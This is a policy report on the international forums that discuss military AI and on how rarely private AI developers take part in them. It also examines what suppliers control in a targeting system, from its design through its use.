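# Private AI Developers in International Talks on Military AI: Why They Are Often Absent and What a Dialogue Could Cover

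## The international talks on military AI

Military AI means artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, one part of military AI, for more than a decade in a treaty body in Geneva. Since 2023 the talks have widened in scope and spread to the United Nations General Assembly in New York, a series of summits that the Netherlands began, and a political declaration that the United States drafted. Governments make the decisions in all of them. Private companies design, supply and update most of the systems under discussion, but many of those companies seldom attend.

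### What the talks are about

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN guidance defines it in nearly the same way, as a system that identifies, selects and engages targets with no human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An armed drone that searches an area and strikes whatever fits a stored target profile would qualify. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, but armed forces have not yet deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

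A decision-support system gives people analysis or recommendations, for instance on targets, and leaves the decision to them. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Other decision-support systems recommend courses of action to commanders in combat.

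Armed forces also use general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The companies that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. A general-purpose model has no fixed military function, so an analyst can use it to summarise reports and an engineer can build it into a decision-support system or a weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing treaties and principles fail to distinguish older autonomous weapons from newer AI-powered ones, some of which run on models originally built for civilian use.

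These distinctions largely determine which forum covers a system. The Geneva treaty talks deal only with autonomous weapons. If software proposes a target and an officer approves the strike, the system falls outside the definition above, even if the officer had very little time to think. Decision-support systems and general models are therefore left to the newer, broader forums, which have so far produced only voluntary commitments and further meetings. No forum is yet writing binding rules that cover all of these systems.

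States also argue over different kinds of outcome. A binding rule is a legal obligation that a state accepts, usually by joining a treaty. A norm of responsible behaviour is a shared expectation, usually non-binding, of how a state or company should act. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misunderstandings or accidents between rivals. Klare reports that delegates at a UN meeting in June 2026 had versions of all three before them: a legally binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information between states.

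| Forum | Convener | Who decides, and how | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | The treaty's 128 states parties | States parties, by consensus | Autonomous weapon systems |
| First Committee of the UN General Assembly | The United Nations | All 193 member states, by vote | Military AI in general, with separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on nuclear command |
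| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | The Netherlands, South Korea and later hosts | Each state endorses the final document or declines | Military AI in general |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | The United States | Each state endorses the text or declines | Military AI in general |

### The CCW expert group

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works through separate protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore take the form of another protocol. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, despite its name, is made up of government delegations. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a survey of the forums, explains that any state may attend, as may outside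 organisations, but only the parties decide. They decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a proposal.

The group's most recent phase began in 2023, when the parties told it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Delegates were to work out what an agreement might contain and leave for later whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and from 2024 brought successive versions of a "rolling text" to the sessions. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 states took that view.

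Support for the text grew while its content was still changing. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (October 2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, reported that phrases on human control and protection were no longer in the draft after three years of discussion. If so, the number of states backing the text is a poor measure of how much it would restrain them.

At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening talks on a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. During the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, most of the treaty's members, that supported a binding instrument or were merely open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary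 norms. Russia raised procedural objections and held that international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how, already governs these weapons. Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to block the proposal.

The parties agreed to give the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is done. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. Both views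 have some merit. The task has moved forward since 2023, from the "elements" of an instrument to the instrument itself. But the parties have put off the decision about legal force, as they did in 2023, and in 2028 they will face it under the same rule that blocked it this time.

### The General Assembly and its First Committee

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. Every UN member has a seat and a vote, and a majority can approve a resolution even if powerful states object. The full Assembly then votes on it, usually in December. However, these resolutions are not legally binding. The Assembly uses them to express the majority's view, request reports and set up meetings.

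According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons until late 2024. The General Assembly then adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), had 22 sponsors, including the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution led to a report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), which summarised states' submissions on the opportunities and dangers, without prejudice to any state's position.

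The United States changed sides on the second resolution, which the committee approved on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation feared it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The resolution was modest by comparison. According to the text on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it convened a three-day informal meeting in Geneva for states to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing proposals for norms and possible next steps.

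That meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants worried most about speed, because AI shortens the time for human judgement in combat. Many of them thought this raised the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. They reached no consensus on how to respond, and Russia opposed any binding measure. There was more agreement on procedure. Just Security reports that most states wanted a permanent and universal UN process, and that many of them saw an open-ended working group, a standing series of meetings that every member state can join, as the obvious format. Several said the group should keep to specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

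The third resolution followed on 30 October 2026. South Korea and the Netherlands again led it, and 171 states voted in favour, according to the article *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* on the South Korean government's website (Nguyen, 2026). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, with meetings in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. This seems a lighter arrangement than the working group many had hoped for. Timing may partly explain the caution, since the committee had to vote three weeks before the CCW conference and many states wanted to know what would happen to the expert group before committing to something new.

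The committee also handles two narrower subjects in separate resolutions. Austria leads one on autonomous weapons. It passed in 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, whose *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the number in favour at 163 in October 2026. Talks on these weapons now run in New York as well as Geneva, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin date this shift to 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The other resolution, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, had less support. The committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state supported it in the full Assembly vote.

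Much of the disagreement over where to hold talks is about whether decisions should require consensus. Critics blame consensus for the slow pace of disarmament, but many states think it protects their national security because it lets them block any outcome that goes against their interests. According to Just Security, this is why many major military powers want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW. Russia told the June meeting that it could accept a dialogue on military AI if it ran by consensus and included all the big powers. It suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus and had been unable to meet formally in 2026 because the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies. China voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the June meeting and supports a new UN process. It also publicly supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons,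 though its military interests give it reasons not to hurry.

One way to draw the United States and Russia into any new process would be to promise them a consensus rule, which would let them block what they disliked. The drawback, as the CCW shows, is that a forum that needs the consent of the leading military powers may wait a long time for it. A forum that decides by vote can act without those powers, but it cannot make them follow its decisions.

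### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include people other than diplomats. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside governments. The first summit met in The Hague in 2023, the second in Seoul in 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. The hosts excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia has called the process "destructive".

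REAIM has no membership and takes no votes. Each summit produces a non-binding document that governments can choose to endorse. These documents mostly contain commitments that few armed forces would dispute in public, such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law. The list of endorsing states is therefore the main sign of a document's political weight, and the 2026 list was much shorter than the previous one.

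| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 (as of 26 February 2026) | no | no |

The counts in the table come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. It reports that 40 of the 85 states attending in 2026 endorsed the result. Reports from the days around the summit give a lower number. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put it at 35 of the 80 states present, and Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, also have 35. Most likely a few governments signed after the summit ended, so the later figure is the better one to use. On either count, fewer than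 half of the governments that attended endorsed the result.

It is less certain why so many held back. The summit took place months later than planned, and by then Washington's relations with both Beijing and Europe had worsened. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that governments unsure of where they stand with the great powers hesitate to sign principles those powers might oppose. The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Some observers thought that the new UN track had drawn support away from the summits. RSIS rejects this, arguing that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both and mean them to complement each other. Whatever the sponsors intended, a foreign ministry with few staff could still have come to prefer the UN.

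In the 2026 document, states took up only two of the five core recommendations that the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body attached to the process, had published in September 2025. These were to anchor military AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. States left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. In October 2026, on the initiative of the same two governments, the First Committee approved what looks like a time-limited version of the dialogue mechanism.

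When the A Coruña summit ended, it was unclear whether there would be another. In June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The states behind REAIM still value it for bringing different groups together, particularly the private sector.

### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 and released an updated text that November, with new signatories including the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, not a binding treaty or a detailed framework for regulation. A government joins by endorsing the principles, and no outside body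 has power over how it applies them.

For a time, the declaration's signatories did practical work under it to help one another build expertise. Horowitz and Kahn would like the REAIM process to take over part of that work. One reason to move it is that, according to Just Security, the United States had suspended its efforts by July 2026, despite considerable interest among like-minded states. The declaration depends on the United States as its convener, so it has little to sustain it without US interest.

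### New meeting places since mid-2026

UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026, and in October it announced a forum on military AI for participants from every relevant sector, including companies. Governments do not negotiate there, and the institute cannot commit them to anything. Yet ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports director Robin Geiss as saying that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, have helped fund the centre. The United States has also been willing to discuss AI risks directly with China, outside the UN. Its refusal to take part in the General Assembly's process therefore does not mean that it refuses to discuss the subject at all.

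## What the companies control

Companies settle much of how a military AI system behaves through design choices they make long before it is deployed. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that this is why states need a shared framework for industry conduct. How much the international talks lose when companies stay away depends on which firms make which choices, and on whether a government can find out about those choices and overrule them.

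### The suppliers

Private firms dominate the development of military AI and also have a part in using it, according to *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that draws on its new mapping of the industry. The suppliers fall into four broad types, although some companies belong to more than one.

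| Type of company | What it mainly sells | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Long-established arms maker | Aircraft, missiles, ships and vehicles, increasingly with AI inside | Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Norinco |
| Defence-technology company | Software and autonomous systems, mainly for armed forces | Anduril, Palantir, Helsing |
| Cloud or chip provider | Data storage, computing power, processors | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia |
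| Frontier developer | General-purpose AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

Established arms makers still earn most of the money from arms sales. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) puts the combined arms revenues of the hundred largest producers at a record $766 billion in 2025, with the top ten earning 47 per cent. To add AI to their products, weapons companies have developed their own expertise, partnered with AI companies or invested in them, according to Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026).

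Defence-technology companies are much smaller but growing faster. Two American firms entered the ranking for 2025. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems, came 80th with arms revenues of $1.89 billion. Palantir, whose software combines and analyses military data, came 93rd with $1.37 billion. Together they earned less than 0.5 per cent of the top hundred's total. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that both have increased their share of US defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

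The 27 European companies in the ranking raised their arms revenues by 13 per cent in 2025, to $182 billion. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, reports that governments in Europe and elsewhere worry about sovereignty and have begun to seek deeper partnerships with domestic technology firms. It names Germany's Helsing and Finland's ICEYE among the newer European suppliers.

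In China the state owns the largest arms makers, including Norinco, so government and supplier are harder to tell apart. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) notes that the government declared in 2017 that it would speed up "intelligentisation", the integration of AI and other new technologies into its forces. China also has private developers, such as DeepSeek, that publish models for anyone to download. A SIPRI backgrounder on export controls notes that many AI models are multi-purpose and open source, and that demand for them in military systems is growing. If an army downloads such a model, the developer may not know that it is supplying the military.

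Cloud providers sell the storage and computing power on which much of this software runs. According to Chatham House, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology firms between 2018 and 2022. Chip companies sell the processors, and some also invest in the firms that use them, as Nvidia has in the model developer Reflection AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, divides the AI supply chain into five layers and finds that some AI firms are active in all of them. A defence ministry may therefore get its cloud hosting, AI models and software from the same company.

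Frontier developers came to this market last. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced three more of the same size for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the July awards would total $600 million if the Pentagon took up all its options. In Google's announcement, Kelly (2025) also called $200 million a ceiling. The awards were for developing "AI agent workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, across a "variety of mission areas", according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform for generative AI from several of these companies. It has since made agreements with seven AI companies for its classified systems, as *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems* reports. Anthropic is not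 among them because of a dispute over permitted uses.

These sums are small by the standards of the arms trade. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million with one developer in a single year, that company would rank far below SIPRI's 100 largest arms companies. But revenue is a poor guide to a developer's influence over how a system behaves. Several contractors can build the same general model into their products, and its developer's decisions then affect all of them.

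### A targeting system from design to use

A hypothetical decision-support system searches drone footage for mobile rocket launchers and shows the likely ones to an officer, who decides whether to strike. A defence ministry orders the system from a defence-technology company, which adds a frontier developer's model and runs the product on a commercial cloud. Armed forces already use or are considering each of these arrangements.

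The work begins with the requirement, which states what the system must do. Traditionally a ministry wrote it and invited bids. Ministries that want AI quickly now tend to work it out with suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin argue that this conversation can force officials to explain why they need the system and whether something simpler would do, but they warn that it can also become a way for industry to shape military requirements. The ministry makes the formal decision and can see everything under discussion, but it may not hear about options that the supplier does not sell.

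The supplier then chooses the training data. If most of the footage shows launchers in open country in summer, the system may do badly in snow or in a town, and may misidentify a type of civilian lorry that rarely appeared in the data. A ministry that provides footage knows that part of the data well, but it usually depends on the supplier's description of the rest. Even with full access, harmful biases would be hard to find by inspection because the datasets are so large.

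Companies also control the threshold for flagging an object as a possible target. The software scores each vehicle on how closely it resembles a launcher and alerts the officer when the score reaches the threshold. Suppose the footage contains 100 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles. At a strict threshold, the system finds 70 launchers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other vehicles, producing 50 false alerts. At a looser one, it finds 90 launchers but wrongly flags 5 per cent, producing 500 false alerts. The supplier could truthfully advertise the looser setting as 95 per cent accurate on vehicles other than launchers, yet 500 of its 590 alerts, or about 85 per cent, would be false.

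The company's engineers normally set the default threshold, and whether officers can change it depends on the product. The ministry can easily see the threshold, but to know what it means in practice, the ministry also needs the error rates behind it and the mix of vehicles in the test, because a larger share of alerts are false when real targets are rare.

The supplier also runs the first tests and picks the conditions, such as the weather, the terrain and the enemy's use of camouflage or jamming. Conventional hardware is easier to check, because an aircraft or missile behaves predictably under the same conditions and engineers can repeat the measurement. Evaluators of machine-learning systems must rely mainly on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. If nobody can explain how the system got from an input to an output, engineers will also struggle to find the cause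 of a failure. The ministry receives a test report, which it can check only if it has its own testers or hires some.

The officers also want to question the system in plain language and have it summarise intelligence reports, so the supplier builds in a general-purpose model from a frontier developer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Palantir has embedded generative AI in its defence products, and armed forces have reportedly used those products for operational planning and surveillance in Ukraine. The developer of the general-purpose model chose its training data and decided what it should refuse to do, probably with civilian customers mostly in mind, and the developer's usage policy may prohibit some military uses. The ministry has no contract with the developer, and even the supplier knows only what the developer has disclosed or what its own tests have shown.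 The state probably knows less about this model than about any other part of the system.

Hosting adds another company, the cloud provider, which decides where its data centres are and how its staff maintain them, and could in principle suspend the service. The ministry can see little of the infrastructure behind the service it rents. The location of that infrastructure can matter a great deal in war. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) describes how Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, which also provided a wide range of civilian services. A ministry can avoid some of this dependence by running the software on its own classified network, but the supplier and the model developer may then no longer see how officers use the system and where it goes wrong.

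Under an arrangement known as "AI as a service", the supplier provides a product and continuously updates it after delivery, usually through a cloud platform. These updates are militarily useful because an enemy can find countermeasures to an AI system within months. Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Britain's reformed procurement model, which its defence ministry presents as faster, still allows up to three years for a digital programme.

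Frequent updates make a ministry's earlier test results less reliable, because those results come from a version that its officers no longer use. An update that helps the software recognise launchers under camouflage nets could also make it more likely to mistake lorries under tarpaulins for launchers. The company decides what goes into each update and, unless the contract provides otherwise, when to release it, though the ministry may receive release notes.

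During operations, officers may also need help from the supplier's staff. SIPRI expects that suppliers will need to constantly monitor and refine many AI products while they are in use, and that armed forces without enough technical knowledge will rely on their advice. The officer still decides whether to strike, but if the system suddenly produces twice as many alerts as the day before, it may well take a company engineer to tell whether the enemy has moved more launchers or the software has a fault.

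### Knowledge, control and early sight of failures

Through this process, a company can gain technical knowledge, keep control over the product and learn of its failures early. A company often has all three advantages but may have only one or two, and a government would look for each in a different place.

Technical knowledge means knowing how the system works, what data went into it and which tests it failed before release. In the example, the supplier and the model developer each have only part of this knowledge. The supplier has the footage and the threshold tests, while the developer knows how its model behaved in training. The armed force knows about tactics, the battlefield and what officers do under pressure.

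A company controls its product after the sale to the extent that it can change, restrict or withdraw it. This control is strongest when the product runs on the company's own servers and weakest when an army has downloaded the model, because the developer cannot recall or remotely update that copy.

Who first learns of a failure depends on who receives the system's data. A supplier that monitors the same product for several customers may notice a fault in one country before it does harm in another. On a closed military network, the army will see the fault first and may have reasons not to disclose it. Company engineers are therefore likely to know most about failures before delivery and faults that recur across customers, but not always about how a system fails in combat.

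### What a state can get by contract

Supporters of industry involvement argue that governments cannot write workable rules without these firms. According to SIPRI, many states have noted that companies often develop and maintain the technology, and that involving them can keep rules technically realistic. The same states have insisted that governance decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states".

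A strong reply is that a government is the customer and can refuse to buy until the supplier hands over the information it wants. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the contract "determines what the supplier must deliver and prove" and who answers for which failures. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens when a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles.

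Contracts work best for giving a ministry control over the software it buys. It can insist on approving every update, keeping an older version available and running the software on its own machines. If a supplier refuses its terms, the ministry can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it signed with seven companies and left out Anthropic. However, a ministry that holds back an update until it has finished testing may leave its forces with software that the enemy has learned to fool. Bargaining power is also very uneven, and a small state that buys a finished product from abroad will probably get the standard terms.

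Knowledge is harder to obtain. A contract can give the ministry documents and access to the system, but officials still need to understand them and test the supplier's claims. In November 2025 Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot "AI Model Arena", developed with the British company Advai, to evaluate models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Many governments have nothing comparable, though they could hire outside evaluators. Commercial secrecy is also an obstacle, particularly for a general model whose developer is not a party to the contract. Nor can a contract make a company explain system behaviour that its own engineers do not understand.

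Contracts are least effective at giving governments early knowledge of failures. A ministry can require its supplier to report every fault in the systems the ministry has bought, but it cannot easily demand the fault records of another country's army, and that army would probably not let the supplier share them. Only the supplier would then see the pattern of failures across all its customers.

The claim that states cannot govern without the companies is therefore too strong for a large and technically capable buyer. The United States could obtain most of what it needs by contract, and China could instruct the arms makers it owns. But only the government that signs a contract gets the information it provides, and most members of the General Assembly have never bought a frontier model for their armed forces or tested one. Governments that have could share what they learned, but the need to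 protect their own secrets and their suppliers' would limit how much. Companies in the talks would face similar limits, though they could explain general matters, such as how updates work or what a test can establish, without revealing any customer's system.

How much this matters also depends on the rule under discussion. Diplomats can write a ban on AI in targeting without asking any company's advice, because it tells armed forces what they may not do. But a rule that armed forces must retest a system after every significant update requires someone to decide which updates are significant, and at present many of the people best placed to judge work for the suppliers.

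## Which companies have taken part so far

Few of those suppliers are named in the public records of the talks. Microsoft appears in most of these records, and several smaller defence firms have spoken at meetings since 2025. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears in the Secretary-General's 2025 report, on the agenda of the June 2026 meeting in Geneva or on the public list of UNIDIR roundtable members.

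A company can take part by submitting written views, speaking, sponsoring an event or attending to listen. Listening often leaves no public record, so a company that is not named in a programme may still have attended.

### Written views for the Secretary-General

In February 2025 UNODA asked states for their views on military AI. It also wrote to civil society, scientists and industry in a letter dated 13 February, about eight weeks before the 11 April deadline (UNODA, 2025). The report that the UN General Assembly received in June reproduces 50 submissions.

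| Who submitted | Number |
|---|---|
| States | 31 |
| Civil society groups | 12 |
| Scientific community, including UNIDIR | 3 |
| European Union | 1 |
| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | 1 |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | 1 |
| Companies (Microsoft) | 1 |

The companies' silence looks less unusual given that only 31 of the UN's 193 members replied in time, and the United States was not among them. However, a government that missed the deadline still has a seat and a vote in the First Committee, while a company has neither. Other firms may also have written late. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, late submissions are in its online documents library.

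In a five-page text, Microsoft argues that AI could improve cyber defence, logistics and targeting accuracy, but warns of accidental escalation and of models spreading to armed groups. The company wants explicit international norms on what behaviour is acceptable, and human judgement over the use of force. It also wants flexible regulation without "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements", and international frameworks that include voluntary industry codes and joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. As a supplier, Microsoft has commercial reasons to prefer flexible rules, but states asked for flexibility too.

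The submission contains little technical evidence. It mentions some of Microsoft's security products but no military customer, error rate or failure. A diplomat would not learn much from it about thresholds, updates or test results, which are the subjects suppliers know most about.

### The June 2026 exchange in Geneva

The three-day informal exchange was open to companies as well as to states, academics and civil society. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda, lists 18 expert speakers, three of them from companies:

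- Arif Furkan Mendi, a director at the Turkish defence software company HAVELSAN, in the session on current trends.
- Michael Karimian, Microsoft's director of digital diplomacy, in the session on design, development and testing.
- Rahul Singh, co-founder and vice-president for engineering of the Indian drone maker ideaForge, in the session on sale, procurement and operation.

Companies had a sixth of the expert places on this agenda, which shows only what the organisers planned. Two of the three companies sell mainly to armed forces and other security customers.

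The agenda also set aside an hour on the last day for non-governmental initiatives, which companies shared with UN bodies, regional organisations, the Red Cross, academics and campaigners. UNODA invited industry to "showcase applied use cases" in which AI had strengthened peace and security, which is close to an invitation to present products. The session on design and testing was more demanding, with guiding questions on the limits of current testing and the private sector's role in building safe systems.

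Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that most of the large technology companies working in the field took no active part, but they do not name the companies. The three work for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, which campaign on free expression and privacy. Their account is consistent with the agenda, where Microsoft is the only large American technology company.

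Companies were marginal participants, and Joris and colleagues also found that delegates said little about them. Delegates talked almost entirely about states' obligations under international law. They paid little attention to states' duty to regulate their suppliers, or to the suppliers' own responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

Companies received more attention at side events. During the lunch break on 16 June, UNIDIR, UNODA, the UN human rights office and SIPRI held one on the role of industry, where SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard described the range of companies involved. The event page, the United Nations' *Private Actors, Public Stakes*, lists no speakers and has no presentation materials, so it is unclear whether any company spoke. The peace organisation PAX and Privacy International organised another on the role of large technology companies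 in military uses of data. Delegates could attend the whole official meeting without going to either event.

### Companies at the REAIM summits

REAIM has probably drawn more companies than any UN meeting, because its founders wanted them there. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, had nearly 2,000 delegates from governments, businesses, academia and civil society, according to The Hindu's *REAIM summit*. REAIM's 2024 Seoul text, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, invited industry to "actively engage" in work such as confidence-building and the exchange of good practice.

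*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) names Microsoft and South Korea as supporters of the Seoul summit. Microsoft also co-hosted a session there with UNIDIR.

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a closed roundtable for industry representatives in A Coruña in February 2026, before launching their proposal for a framework on company conduct. UNIDIR (2026) reports that participants discussed how they saw the risks, how others might misuse their systems and where checks on those systems fall short. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. UNIDIR names only the organisations already working with it on the framework: Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military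 Domain* states that other contributors have chosen to stay off the public list.

This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell who proposed what, even if it helps companies speak freely. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reports that the opening panel at A Coruña recommended shortening military procurement to keep pace with AI. It does not say whether the idea came from a company, an official or an academic. Faster procurement could benefit both armed forces and their suppliers, so it would help to know who was asking for it.

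None of these accounts lists every company at a summit. They mostly refer to businesses or the technology industry in general, and a firm they do not mention may well have spoken from the main stage. The accounts therefore cannot show that any particular company stayed away from REAIM.

### The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

It is also unclear which companies, if any, have attended the CCW expert group's sessions. Accounts of the sessions focus on governments' positions. An outsider might not notice a company's involvement if its engineer came as an adviser to a national delegation or with a trade association.

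The written views from 2025 do not fill this gap, because the General Assembly asked contributors to concentrate on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and Microsoft followed that request.

At least one defence-technology company has publicly debated the regulation of autonomous weapons, though outside the treaty process. Digital Watch's *Pre 10*, a record of a discussion among diplomats, companies, engineers and campaigners, reports that Benjamin Tallis of Helsing presented these weapons as an evolution of existing principles of military command and control. Austria's ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter called for binding rules at the same session. If Tallis is right, the case for a new treaty is weaker, because armed forces could extend the controls they already have. Delegates in the expert group would benefit from discussing that claim with someone who builds the systems.

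### UNIDIR's roundtable

UNIDIR and SIPRI have set up separate channels for companies to talk to officials without joining a negotiation. The oldest is the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR launched with Microsoft at Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024.

UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members, six of them from companies. Two work for Microsoft and one each for Fujitsu, Hitachi America and the British firms Advai and Cassi AI. Most of the others are researchers, including several from China, Russia and the United States, but some are officials from the Dutch, Kenyan and Singaporean governments. As with the framework, some members have asked UNIDIR not to publish their names, and membership does not commit anyone to a position.

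Participants at the Bellagio meeting reviewed how armed forces were using AI and chose six priorities for further work: building a knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, management over a system's whole life, and the risk of destabilisation. Afina and Persi Paoli made recommendations under each heading. They recommended that UNIDIR maintain a lexicon of terms, because governments and engineers often use the same words differently, and a list of risks. They recommended that states look for incentives for companies and armed forces to comply with agreed norms. They also called for "red lines" based on evidence instead of exaggerated fears. Most of these recommendations are for UNIDIR and governments, and they required little of the companies that attended.

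Microsoft helped launch the roundtable, supplies a third of its listed company members and, alongside eight governments, funds the UNIDIR programme that runs it. This does not show that Microsoft steered the conclusions, and 20 of the 26 listed members come from outside industry. But other firms may be slower to join if they see the roundtable as Microsoft's project.

The roundtable's work has reached the official talks. The joint session in Seoul used the roundtable's six themes, and eight of the 18 expert speakers on the June 2026 agenda, including Karimian, are also on its membership list. UNODA may have drawn on the same small field of specialists, and it also included HAVELSAN and ideaForge, which are not on the list. Still, a company that joins the roundtable will meet many of the people who later speak to governments in Geneva.

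### UNIDIR's conference

UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is larger and open to anyone. The first took place at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 27–28 March 2025, and its programme mostly followed the roundtable's six themes. UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* quotes speakers from Microsoft, Advai, Mozilla and the French defence-technology company Comand AI.

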